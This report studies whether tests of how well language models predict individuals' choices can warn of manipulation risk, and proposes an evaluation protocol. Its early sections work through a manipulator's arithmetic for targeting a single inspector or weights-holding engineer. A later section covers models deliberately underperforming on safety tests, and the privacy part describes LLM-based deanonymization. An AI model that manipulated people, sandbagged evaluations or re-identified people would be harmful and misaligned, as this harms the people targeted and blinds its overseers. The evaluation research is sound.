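Mass fraud doesn't require predicting the choices of specific individuals. Suppose one person in a thousand believes a text message about an unpaid parcel fee. A fraudster who sends it to a million people gets about 1,000 victims without knowing anything about them. The same message is nearly useless against one chosen accountant. Manipulation therefore plausibly requires the ability only when the manipulator needs to influence a particular person. Even then, tailoring the message may add little, as it did in the large trials of political messages.

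A manipulator in a conversation can also replace prediction with trial and error. Suppose that only one of K arguments would work on a particular person, and that after each failed argument the person breaks off contact with probability q. A manipulator who tries the arguments in random order succeeds with probability

success = (1/K) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^(K−1)]

because the right argument is equally likely to come at any point, and the person has to stay through every failure before it. The table compares a manipulator who has ten arguments and no forecast with one whose forecast correctly narrows the ten to four.

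| Chance of breaking off after a failure | Success without a forecast | Success with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 86% |
| 50% | 20% | 47% |
| 100% | 10% | 25% |

A forecast of the target's choices more than doubles a manipulator's chance of success if the target would hang up after one remark that sounds false. If the target is lonely and glad to keep talking, all the forecast does is save time.

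Trial and error is often a kind of prediction, since a skilled manipulator uses each answer to judge what to try next. In the PUPPET experiment, language models that had read a whole conversation had some skill at forecasting how far a person's belief had moved. But this is a different ability from forecasting a loan decision from a year of purchases, and a test based only on such records could miss a manipulative model that is good at reading replies but poor at using records.

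The bottom row of the table describes a target whom the manipulator can approach only once, such as a safety inspector or an engineer with access to a model's weights. Here the manipulator also has to decide whether to make the approach at all. If success is worth G and exposure costs L, the approach pays only when

probability of success > L ÷ (G + L)

If exposure would be nine times as bad for a manipulator as success would be good, the manipulator needs to be more than 90 percent sure of success before trying. A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether any of its predictions are that reliable. A model that correctly predicts the choices of 70 percent of inspectors might still identify two in a hundred who would almost certainly take a bribe, which is enough for a manipulator who needs only one inspector and can use any of them.

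Prediction is most valuable in cases such as whether an inspector will accept a first bribe, but few people targeted this way have a record of similar decisions. A model that can't predict routine, well-recorded choices would probably do badly in these cases, though one that can might also do badly.

### Would the warning come in time?

In the largest persuasion trial, language models changed people's political opinions, and personal data helped very little. Digital twins in the Columbia study predicted people's reactions to unfamiliar material poorly. Models therefore became capable of ordinary persuasion before they could predict individuals well.

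Manipulation may still depend on predicting the individual when the aim is to get one chosen person to do something they would normally refuse. Most trials measure average effects across many people, so they can't show how close models are to being able to do this. If this ability does depend on prediction, a low score on a suitable prediction test would be reassuring, though a high score would not prove that the model is dangerous.

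Google DeepMind already uses some tests in this one-sided way. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry cover the type of knowledge that is necessary, but not sufficient, for helping someone cause harm, so low scores are an indirect sign of lower risk. This reasoning is weaker for choice prediction because a manipulator who can't predict someone's choice can try several arguments, while someone who lacks the relevant biology can't easily get around the gap.

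A correlation between prediction and manipulation across models wouldn't be enough to show that the prediction test is a useful warning sign, because newer models tend to be better at most things. If a general benchmark correlates at 0.8 with choice prediction and at 0.8 with manipulation, those two will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if only general ability connects them. The prediction test would then add no information about manipulation beyond the general benchmark. To find out whether it adds any, researchers need prediction and manipulation scores for the same models. Huang and colleagues scored 20 models on predicting individuals, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 on persuasion, but neither study measured both abilities. Apollo Research found that precursor tests for another dangerous capability were a poor guide to direct tests, which is a reason to check before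 relying on the prediction score.

### What a direct test of manipulation involves

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person rated a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic for at least five rounds with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, they told it not to deceive people or make up false information.

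Afterwards, people gave their rating again and made choices that appeared to have real consequences. In the American version of the policy experiment, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiment, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on the investment plan they had just made. In the health experiment, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

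| Topic | Strengthening a belief | Reversing a belief | Petition or adviser | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Model beat cards | Model beat cards | Model beat cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Model beat cards, especially when told to manipulate | Model beat cards | No clear difference | Model beat cards |
| Health | Cards beat the model that was not told to manipulate | Model did better only when told to manipulate | No clear difference | No clear difference |

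When the model was told to manipulate people in the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one of the eight manipulative tactics the researchers looked for, compared with 8.8 percent without that instruction. But the instruction did not clearly affect how often the model changed people's beliefs about policy or got them to sign the petition.

People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it disparaged another group or made them distrust their surroundings. These are only correlations, so appeals to fear may put people off, or the model may make them when someone is already resisting. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did.

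The number of manipulative tactics a model used did not consistently predict its success, even though both were measured in the same conversations. Akbulut and colleagues had pointed out that if the link were strong, developers could count tactics before release to estimate a model's impact. The result is a reason for caution about indirect measures, and a choice-prediction score is even less direct because it comes from a different task and usually from different people.

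The study doesn't isolate manipulation, because it counts any change in the intended direction as a success, including a change that came from a good argument. The model may also have made fewer good arguments when it tried to frighten people, so the similar results don't prove that the tactics are harmless.

Success on one topic did not predict success on another, and people in India differed from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A prediction test checked only against American survey answers could therefore be a poor guide to the risk for Indian investors. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work, so their results don't show how much forecasting each person's choices would have helped.

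### Is prediction safer and cheaper to measure?

Researchers can't ethically let a model ruin someone's finances to test whether it can, so Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low. This makes it harder to know what their results mean for serious fraud. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

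A prediction test can use serious decisions that people have already made, although the records it needs create privacy risks.

A prediction test is also much easier to repeat than a manipulation study. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has entries dated between February and October 2026 for eight general-purpose Gemini models, not counting the Omni, image and audio versions. Repeating the manipulation study at full size for each would take more than 80,000 participants. Once researchers have a set of past decisions, they can score a new model on it in an afternoon, including unfinished versions from during training.

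But the easiest test to run is less closely related to manipulation than a test of response prediction, which needs data from randomised experiments. Evaluators could reuse data from old experiments, such as those on the South African loan letters or the New York reminders about financial aid, but only to check forecasts for groups of similar people.

### Theory of mind as an alternative

Tests of theory of mind are even easier to run, and they need no personal data. In the classic example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The model must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A model that answers "the basket" has kept track of Sally's false belief.

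Manipulators need to keep track of what their target knows. A fraudster who poses as the chief executive has to keep in mind whether the accountant knows that the real one is on a plane. In a live conversation, this skill may matter more than a forecast of the accountant's choices based on past purchases.

Almost anybody in Sally's position would look in the basket, so a model could get every such question right without being able to tell one person from another. Its personalisation gain could be zero. Theory-of-mind tests are therefore a poor measure of whether a model can pick the one accountant in fifty who would pay without checking.

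Knowing what someone believes may not be enough to predict what they will do. In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu and colleagues gave models short stories, such as one about a shopper who picks up a can of crisps without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but when asked whether the shopper would pay or report the problem, it was right only about half the time. Newer models may have closed this gap, but the result shows that a model can identify what someone believes without reliably predicting what they will do.

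Evaluators could compare theory-of-mind and choice-prediction tests by giving both to models already tested for manipulation in human studies, then keep whichever better predicts the studies' results after controlling for general ability. Theory of mind seems more promising for a manipulator who adapts during a conversation, while choice prediction is closer to the task of choosing a victim from a list.

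### What developers and regulators do now

Google DeepMind has had a threshold for manipulation since the third version of its safety framework, announced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory.

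An "alert threshold", which a model reaches before the main threshold, gives staff time to respond. When a model reaches it, they assess how close the model is to the main threshold and draw up a plan, which will usually include safeguards. If they judge the risk acceptable and the main threshold still distant, they may instead adjust the alert threshold. A model that reaches the main threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that its release would be acceptably safe. The company also recommends stronger protection for the model's weights at that point.

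In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, including a section on independent testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological harm, but none on manipulation.

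OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in the first version, published in December 2023, and *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, names persuasion and autonomy as the most worrying categories. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks in other ways, including limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

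The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closest to addressing individual prediction. Developers of the most capable models that sign it must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which it describes as including personalised targeting and attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers. But developers set their own risk levels. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, but only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues note. A model that merely predicts what someone will do would not meet that condition.

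Other organisations test influence more directly. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) placed most of the models it tested in its "yellow zone" for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively. Yellow means a model has passed an early-warning line but not the red line that calls for suspending its development or release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run the persuasion trial by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, but it has no power to set thresholds for companies.

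Google DeepMind's framework has no threshold for predicting one person's choices, and no other developer or regulator is known to have set one.

### Would a result change anything?

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is a good reason to doubt the value of this test, since a company that doesn't track persuasion seems unlikely to delay a release because a model is good at predicting loan applications. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because it might only mean that the model is a better recommender.

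A developer could use a model's score on a prediction test to decide whether it should go through an expensive human study. In an invented example, 10 of 100 new models are dangerously manipulative, and the test flags 8 of them and 27 of the 90 safe ones. The developer would run 35 human studies instead of 100 but miss two dangerous models. Only about 23 percent of the flagged models would be dangerous, so a flag would justify further testing but not, by itself, restrictions on the model.

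Google DeepMind's framework could already accommodate such a test. When a model changes after its first release, the company may run lighter versions of its evaluations, including automated benchmarks, to check that the model is still below the thresholds. The framework also has a lower tier of "tracked" levels, one of which covers stealth and situational awareness, two abilities a model would need to undermine human control. Manipulation has no tracked level yet, but the company may add more tracked levels.

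A tracked level for choice prediction would be premature, because nobody has shown that the score predicts success at manipulation. A more useful response to a high score would be a human study in which some participants talk to a model that has their personal records and others talk to the same model without access to theirs. If the records make no difference, developers can stop worrying about this route to manipulation, at least for that kind of conversation.

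### Beneficial uses and the risk of a public benchmark

The same ability is useful to the people whose choices a model predicts. An assistant that books flights has to judge whether its user would pay $80 more to avoid leaving at five in the morning. If it can't, it must either ask about everything or book flights the user doesn't want.

The stakes are higher for patients who can't communicate, since their relatives often misjudge which treatment they would want. In 2024 the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model fine-tuned on a patient's writing and records to estimate their choice. Such a prediction can inform relatives without replacing them, though some people would object to a machine having any part in the decision. The proposal needs a large personalisation gain, which an evaluator of manipulation would count as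 a warning sign.

A developer that responded to a high score by making its model worse at predicting individuals would therefore harm these uses. It could try to block harmful requests instead, but the purpose of a prediction is hard to tell from the request. For example, a charity and a fraudster might both ask which of 50 people is most likely to send money this week.

Misuse is easier to recognise when someone asks the model to write the message. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Developers can evidently train models to refuse openly harmful persuasion, but a letter offering an expensive loan to a worried woman would be much harder to recognise as misuse.

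A public benchmark could also make the problem worse, because developers could train on it. Fine-tuning modestly improved predictions about individuals in Huang and colleagues' study. If developers train on a benchmark, either the score rises without a general improvement, which makes the score useless as a warning, or the models get better at predicting people.

One more benchmark would add little to the incentive to build this ability, because advertisers, lenders and shops already pay for better forecasts. But publishing a large set of personal records paired with real decisions would help a developer more than publishing a score, because such data is hard to obtain.

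A high score in choice prediction is also good advertising, unlike a high score in most dangerous capabilities. No company would boast that its model is unusually helpful to someone making a nerve agent, but millionways already advertises the accuracy of its personality model. Evaluators could withhold the test data and publish only the results, but then outsiders couldn't check whether a high score came from knowing the individuals or from easy questions.

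## How to build the evaluation

An evaluation of individual choice prediction has to measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from information about the specific person rather than from patterns common to people in general. To be relevant to manipulation, it also has to test whether the model's use of that information would help someone change the person's choice. One protocol could do both by having a model first predict ten decisions by each of 1,000 people, and then rank several messages for each person in a much larger randomised trial. Researchers have already tried most of these parts separately.

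### Recruiting people and collecting their records

The evaluators recruit 1,500 adults who agree to share their records and to let a model predict some of their choices. They randomly assign 500 of them to a development group, which goes through the study a month before the others. The evaluators use this group to write prompts, fit statistical models and learn how common each choice is. The remaining 1,000 are the test group, and the evaluators change nothing once they have seen any of the test group's choices.

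The interviews and questionnaires take hours of each person's time, so they are expensive. Li and colleagues started with just over 120 people and paid more than $8,350 for their interviews and questionnaires, or about $70 each. At that rate, paying 1,500 people would cost about $105,000.

The evaluators collect the records in tiers, and each tier adds to the one before.

| Tier | What the model sees | Who might already have it |
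|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The decision, and how often the development group chose each option | Anyone who has made the same offer before |
| Demographics | Age, sex, education, income and region | A company that sells mailing lists |
| Questionnaire | An hour of answers about personality, values and money | A market research firm |
| Chat history | Six months of conversations with a chatbot | The chatbot's developer, or a thief with the password |
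| Full behavioural trace | Purchases, browsing, messages and location | Someone with access to the person's phone |

The tiers matter because different people could misuse each of them. Most fraudsters couldn't exploit a gain that requires the full trace, but a gain from chat history would be relevant to every company whose chatbot remembers its users. The order of the tiers affects the result, since chat history may add little once the model has seen a questionnaire on the same topics. An extra condition with chat history but no questionnaire would show how much chat history contributes by itself.

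Even the lowest tier includes the development group's choices. Without them, a model could predict less accurately than the base rate because it had no data on how popular an offer was, regardless of how well it predicts individuals.

### Recording predictions before people decide

Each person makes ten decisions over four weeks. Eight are responses to offers from the evaluators with small real stakes, such as whether to take $10 now or $13 in a month, or whether to give part of a bonus to charity. The evaluators drop any offer that nearly everyone in the development group accepted or refused. The other two are decisions that people would face anyway, such as whether to cancel a streaming subscription and whether to switch car insurer. To make sure everyone faces the insurance decision, the evaluators recruit drivers whose policies run out during the study.

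The records stop the day before the first decision. The evaluators then fix the model version and the prompts, and the model gives a probability for each option, once for every person, decision and tier. Each decision has its own prompt, so the wording of one can't give away another. The evaluators give the predictions to an outside organisation, which prevents anyone from changing a forecast after seeing the result. Neither the participants nor the staff who make the offers see the predictions, because knowing the forecast could influence the choice.

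Two weeks after some of the offers, the evaluators repeat them for a random quarter of the test group to measure test-retest agreement.

### What the model has to beat

The evaluators use the development group's records and choices to calculate the base rate, set the demographic rule and fit a simple statistical model, such as decision trees. For decisions that someone has faced before, they also score the guess that the person will make the same choice again.

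Each participant also names a friend or relative, who predicts the same ten decisions. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from an industry group of AI developers, notes that human baselines depend on how much time people have, what they can look up and whether they have an incentive to do well. The evaluators should therefore pay the friends and relatives for accuracy and tell them the base rates. In the study of stroke patients, companions without that help did worse than if they had always guessed the same answer.

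Finally, the evaluators compare the model's predictions with each person's own forecast. People may act differently once they have said what they will do, so only a random half of the test group makes these forecasts, and the evaluators check whether the two halves choose differently. A model that beats people's forecasts about themselves would deserve attention even if it barely beat the statistical model, because it might be predicting lapses that people don't expect, which a seller could exploit.

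Li and colleagues' results show that the measured gain from personal data depends heavily on the baseline. When GPT-4o predicted how people's opinions would respond to a new condition, it was right 39.8 percent of the time from demographics and 63.1 percent of the time when it also had the person's interview and survey answers. Always giving the most common answer was right 58.2 percent of the time. The added data therefore put GPT-4o about 23 points above its demographics-only score, but only about 5 points above the best simple guess.

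The evaluators also give the model another person's records. When Li and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 39.3 percent, so the improvement had come from something specific to the person. However, this test is a poor baseline because the wrong records can mislead a model.

### How many people the choice test needs

For each person, the evaluators subtract the share of the ten decisions that the demographic rule got right from the share that the model got right. The average of these differences is the personalisation gain. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 across people, then

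standard error = 0.15 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.005

A gain of 2 percentage points is about four times the standard error, so it would be very unlikely to arise by luck. The test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain as small as 1.3 points.

The figure of 0.15 is plausible if the model and the rule give different predictions for a fifth of the decisions. Chance alone would then give a standard deviation of √(0.2 ÷ 10), or 0.14, and real differences between people would add a little. With one decision per person, the standard deviation would be about 0.45 and the standard error 1.4 points, so a 2-point gain could easily be due to chance.

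Results for small groups will be much less precise. Among the 100 most anxious people in the test group, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the evaluators could reliably detect only a gain of about 4 points or more.

### A randomised test of response prediction

In the second part, the evaluators want people to do something harmless, such as spending fifteen minutes checking whether they still pay for subscriptions they don't use. They write five truthful messages, including one that mentions the money people might save and one that offers a checklist. The model uses each person's records to rank the five messages for that person. A computer picks one of the five at random and sends it, and the evaluators record whether the person completes the check. Some people get no message, so the evaluators can test whether the messages have any effect.

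Each participant has a one in five chance of receiving the message the model ranked first for them. Those who receive it are therefore a random fifth of the participants, and their completion rate is a fair estimate of the rate if everyone got the model's first choice. The evaluators compare this rate with the rate among participants who received one of the other four messages.

A model could win that comparison by ranking the same good message first for everyone, which requires no knowledge of individuals. The evaluators therefore also compare the message it ranks first for each person with the single message that worked best in a large pilot.

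This part is more relevant to manipulation than choice accuracy is, because it tests the forecast that a manipulator would act on. A model could accurately predict who will complete the task just by learning who finishes optional tasks, but the reminders it ranked first would then work no better than random ones. Even a good result would be evidence only about harmless persuasion, since a model that can predict which true reminder will work on a person may not be able to predict which lie would.

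The trial needs far more people than the choice test. If about 20 percent of people complete the check and N people receive a message, the standard error of the first comparison is

√(0.2 × 0.8 × (5/N + 5/(4N))) = 1/√N

With 1,000 people, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. For a 1-point improvement to be twice its standard error, the trial needs 40,000 people. The comparison with the best single message needs up to 64,000, but fewer if that message is often the model's first choice.

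In the choice test, the model and the demographic rule predict the same ten decisions by the same person, which cancels out much of the noise when they are compared. In the trial, each person supplies only one yes or no, and four-fifths of people receive a message the model didn't pick. The benefit from personal data is also likely to be small, since it added about a point or less in the large political trials.

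The evaluators could reduce the number of participants by sending each person a message about a different small task every week for ten weeks. If the responses were independent, 4,000 people would provide as much information as 40,000 sent one message each, but people may start to ignore the messages. A bank or charity that already sends reminders could run the trial more cheaply using its existing records, if its customers agreed.

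### What could inflate the score

A model may have seen the questions during training. Peng and colleagues raised this concern about earlier tests of digital twins, which relied on well-known surveys and experiments. They invited people back for 19 studies, some with established designs and others unpublished or entirely new. Seeing a question in training mostly teaches a model how common each answer is. This raises its score both with and without personal data, so it affects the personalisation gain less than the scores themselves.

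The problem is more serious if the model was trained on the participants' own answers. The public dataset behind Columbia's digital twins has been downloaded about 15,000 times, so later models may have been trained on copies of it. Yang and colleagues' time-ordered test kept later trades out of the prompt, but Polymarket trades are public and all the trades in the test date from December 2025 or earlier, so they could be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

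If evaluators record the first model's predictions before participants choose, that model can't have trained on the choices. Evaluators will want to reuse the same decisions to test later models, so they must keep the data out of training sets. Recruiting a small new group of participants each year would help show whether they had succeeded. If a model does much better on the stored decisions than on the new ones, while the simple statistical model does equally well on both, the stored data have probably leaked.

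The answer may also be in the person's records. If a woman has told a chatbot that she is switching insurers, predicting that choice is trivial. Evaluators shouldn't delete the remark, because a manipulator could use it too. They should instead mark the decisions that the records give away and report the score with and without those decisions.

Li and colleagues guarded against a similar leak by hiding the answers the model had to infer. They also took their questions about new conditions from a questionnaire whose answers never came up in the interview. Yang and colleagues took their examples of similar behaviour from wallets outside the test set.

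### What could hide a model's ability

Poor prompting can make a capable model look weak. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to measure what a determined user could get from a model with better prompts, tools and more computing time, and Google DeepMind aims to do the same in its evaluations. A result from one mode of a model also may not hold for another. xAI's Grok 4.20, for example, has two modes, one of which uses a single agent.

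The evaluators should try raw records, summaries and retrieval, and fine-tune the model on the development group. More data may not help. In Li and colleagues' test of responses to new conditions, the full interview was the single best length for only 2 of 54 people on each topic. The evaluators should choose the method using the development group, because picking whichever works best on the test group would inflate the score.

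Safety training may lead a model to refuse to predict a private person's behaviour, or to answer "50 percent" every time. Counting refusals as errors would be misleading in a test for misuse, because a fraudster may find a way around them. Suppose a model is right 78 percent of the time when it answers, but refuses a tenth of the questions. Counting the refusals as errors lowers its score to 70 percent, below a demographic rule that is right 74 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues count unreadable answers about trades as errors, which makes sense for evaluating a product but not for measuring potential misuse.

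The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a version of the model with weaker safety restrictions. Outside evaluators without access to such a version could replace each refusal with the base-rate guess and report the refusal rate separately. The randomised trial mostly avoids refusals because ranking reminders is a harmless request. Safety training can also have subtler effects in human studies. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro influenced participants least on health, where they found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. They suspect that built-in safeguards made it less engaging on that topic.

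A model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In a test of choice prediction, the evaluators could present some decisions as routine work for a booking assistant and others as part of a safety evaluation, then compare the scores. They could also include decisions that appear explicitly in the records. A model that gets those wrong but predicts harder ones correctly may be underperforming deliberately, although a faulty prompt could produce the same pattern. Neither check would catch a model that underperforms consistently across all the decisions.

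### Whose choices, and with what at stake

Most studies recruit from paid online panels, whose members may differ from the people a fraudster would choose. Participants in *The Hidden Puppet Master* had an average age of 42, and 72 percent used AI frequently or daily. Such a sample would include few isolated people who have never used a chatbot. Evaluators could recruit a second group through charities that support fraud victims and report its results separately. These participants would need more protection than a panel usually provides.

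Removing unreliable participants can also distort the result. Li and colleagues kept 54 of their original participants after quality checks, and 13 of the 18 who returned two weeks later. Such checks remove careless answers but may also remove people who are harder to predict because they change their minds. The main result should include everyone who finished the study.

The low stakes are harder to fix, since the evaluators' own offers have to be small for ethical reasons. The car insurance decision partly avoids this limit, because it can involve hundreds of dollars and the evaluators don't cause it. Bigger decisions are too rare for a study of this size. If 3 percent of the test group took out a loan during the month, the evaluators would have only 30 borrowers to learn from.

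### Tying a result to a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "bottleneck assessment" for a test of whether a model has an ability whose absence currently helps prevent severe harm. The choice test would be a bottleneck assessment if predicting individuals is a bottleneck for manipulation. The Forum considers it especially difficult to decide what score would show that the bottleneck is gone. Developers may compare the model with human experts, calibrate the score against more realistic tests, or rely on expert judgement with a safety margin.

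The human expert for choice prediction could be an experienced investigator or salesperson who sees the same records as the model. A model that only matches this expert still makes prediction cheaper, which matters more for mass selling than for blackmail.

Suppose experts decide that a gain of 2.5 points over the demographic rule (an invented number) should trigger further testing. A model has a measured gain of 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.9 points, so its true gain could be above the threshold. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains that if it can't rule out that a model has reached one of its main thresholds, it applies safeguards accordingly. By the same logic, this model would need the further tests.

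That policy works badly with a small randomised trial. With 1,000 people, even a model with worthless rankings would typically have an interval reaching about 6 points above zero, so nearly every model would trigger a threshold of 1 point.

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests show how a second stage can work. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that tested separate skills, which put it over the alert threshold. The company then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks. It couldn't solve any of them from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model was below the main threshold.

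For choice prediction, the second stage would be the human study suggested earlier, run with and without giving the model access to personal records. After running both stages on a dozen models, evaluators could set the threshold below the lowest choice-prediction score at which access to the records made a model more influential. A dozen models is a small sample, so they would have to revise the threshold as new results came in.

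A low score would offer only limited reassurance. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that fails a bottleneck test may still contribute to harm in untested ways, and that two models together may do what neither can do alone. Users also tend to find better prompts and tools after a model's release, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin for improvement or treating results as valid for a limited time.

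A new model may be more capable than the last even if a test finds no significant difference between them. Google DeepMind's manipulation test for Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants, 421 of whom talked to a model. It found no significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a test with groups of this size could easily miss a difference of 5 percentage points.

A test of this size also can't show whether a model's most confident predictions are reliable enough for a blackmailer who needs to be 90 percent sure. Suppose that for one of the offers, a model makes near-certain predictions about 20 of the 1,000 people, and 19 are correct. The true success rate could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. To show that it was above 90 percent, the evaluators would need about 140 of these predictions with the same share correct, and therefore about 7,000 people.

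## What privacy allows

If 7,000 people hand over their full behavioural traces for a test, the evaluators will hold all of their purchases, messages and locations. Richer records make the test more informative, because evaluators can see what a model could do with everything a thief might find on a phone. They also make re-identification easier, which means working out who someone in a dataset is after the names have been removed.

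### How much information singles a person out

Each bit of information halves the number of people a record could belong to. Singling out one person among 8 billion therefore takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits. If a share p of people would give a particular answer, that answer supplies log₂(1/p) bits. A yes supplies 1 bit if half of all people would say yes, and about 10 bits if only one in a thousand would.

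People's answers overlap, since someone's politics partly predicts their opinion on taxes. Even if each of 500 answers added only a fifth of a bit of new information, the record would hold 100 bits, about three times the 33 needed to single out one person among everyone alive.

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify one person in a country. Over 80 years there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date, so in a postal area with 10,000 residents, most people share theirs with no one else. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that sex, birth date and ZIP code uniquely identify 87 percent of Americans. Philippe Golle later recalculated the figure as 63 percent.

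An attacker can identify someone from a unique record only with another source that links some of the same facts to a name. Answers to a personality questionnaire seldom appear anywhere else, so a stranger would have little to match them with. The richest data tiers contain purchases, places and life stories, which are much easier to match.

Evaluators could collect shorter interviews, because the digital twins built by Park and colleagues lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted 80 percent of each interview. This would protect privacy only partly, since even 25 minutes of someone's life story may include an employer, a home town and an illness.

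### Netflix and myPersonality

Netflix replaced its customers' names with random numbers before releasing their film ratings for its contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this offered little protection. For the vast majority of customers, no other record in the dataset was similar. An attacker who knew between two and eight of a customer's ratings could often find the rest, even if the dates were off by two weeks and some of the ratings were wrong.

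The researchers then compared the dataset with reviews that people had posted on the Internet Movie Database, often under their own names. They tried only about 50 reviewers and matched two, although *Patterns, predictions, and actions* says that they re-identified many subscribers. Those two subscribers' Netflix ratings seemed to reveal their politics, among other things.

Netflix couldn't have fixed the problem by making the data less precise. One standard method, k-anonymity, makes each combination of identifying facts appear in at least k records. It requires the publisher to know in advance which facts an attacker might have, and with thousands of films, any rating could be one of them. Adding random errors doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that the errors have to be small for contestants to learn anyone's tastes, and the attack works despite small errors.

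In 2009 Netflix planned a second contest with data that would include customers' ages, sexes and ZIP codes. A woman sued that December under the name Jane Doe because she feared that her ratings would reveal she was a lesbian. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, also raised concerns. Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the contest in March 2010.

The Facebook likes that Kosinski and colleagues used to predict personality came from an app called myPersonality, which David Stillwell launched in 2007. Millions of people took its tests, and many agreed to share their profiles for research. Stillwell and Kosinski removed the names and gave approved researchers access. In May 2018, New Scientist reported that a working username and password for the data had been on a public website for about four years, after a lecturer gave them to students for a project. Stillwell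 and Kosinski had stopped sharing the data a month earlier, saying checking projects and complying with regulations took too much time. Facebook banned the app in August, saying its makers had refused an audit.

The participants in myPersonality had consented, and its managers had vetted the recipients. Neither precaution helped once one recipient passed on the password.

### Re-identification by language models

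Text used to be harder to exploit than a table of ratings, because a person had to read it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models remove that obstacle. They found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they gave a description of each user to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 of them (67 percent) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

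The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their own profiles aren't trying to hide. Another of their tests is closer to what an evaluator would face. It used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some details. The model seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though the researchers could check the matches only by hand.

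Lermen and colleagues also matched accounts between large sets. When they allowed only 1 percent of the claimed matches to be wrong, language models linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method. Linking Reddit users across film forums was much harder, and the models linked only 2.8 percent.

A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, so the main change is the lower cost. An evaluator who publishes 1,000 interviews should now assume that someone could try to identify all the participants for a few thousand dollars. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block such attempts, since each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. They did not publish their code or data, and they did not try to unmask genuinely pseudonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit.

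### What European law permits

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict their preferences, reliability or behaviour. Predicting an individual's choices fits this definition almost exactly. The GDPR allows profiling, but evaluators must tell the people they profile and need a legal basis, most plausibly consent or "legitimate interests".

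Evaluators who rely on legitimate interests don't need consent, but they must meet three conditions, which the European Data Protection Board explains in *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary, and people's own interests and rights must not outweigh the evaluators' interest. Finding out whether a model is dangerous could well be a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the evaluators would have to explain why they couldn't get an equally good result from volunteers. People can also object to profiling based on legitimate interests, under *Section 4 Right to object and automated individual decision-making*, and the evaluators must then stop unless they have compelling grounds to continue.

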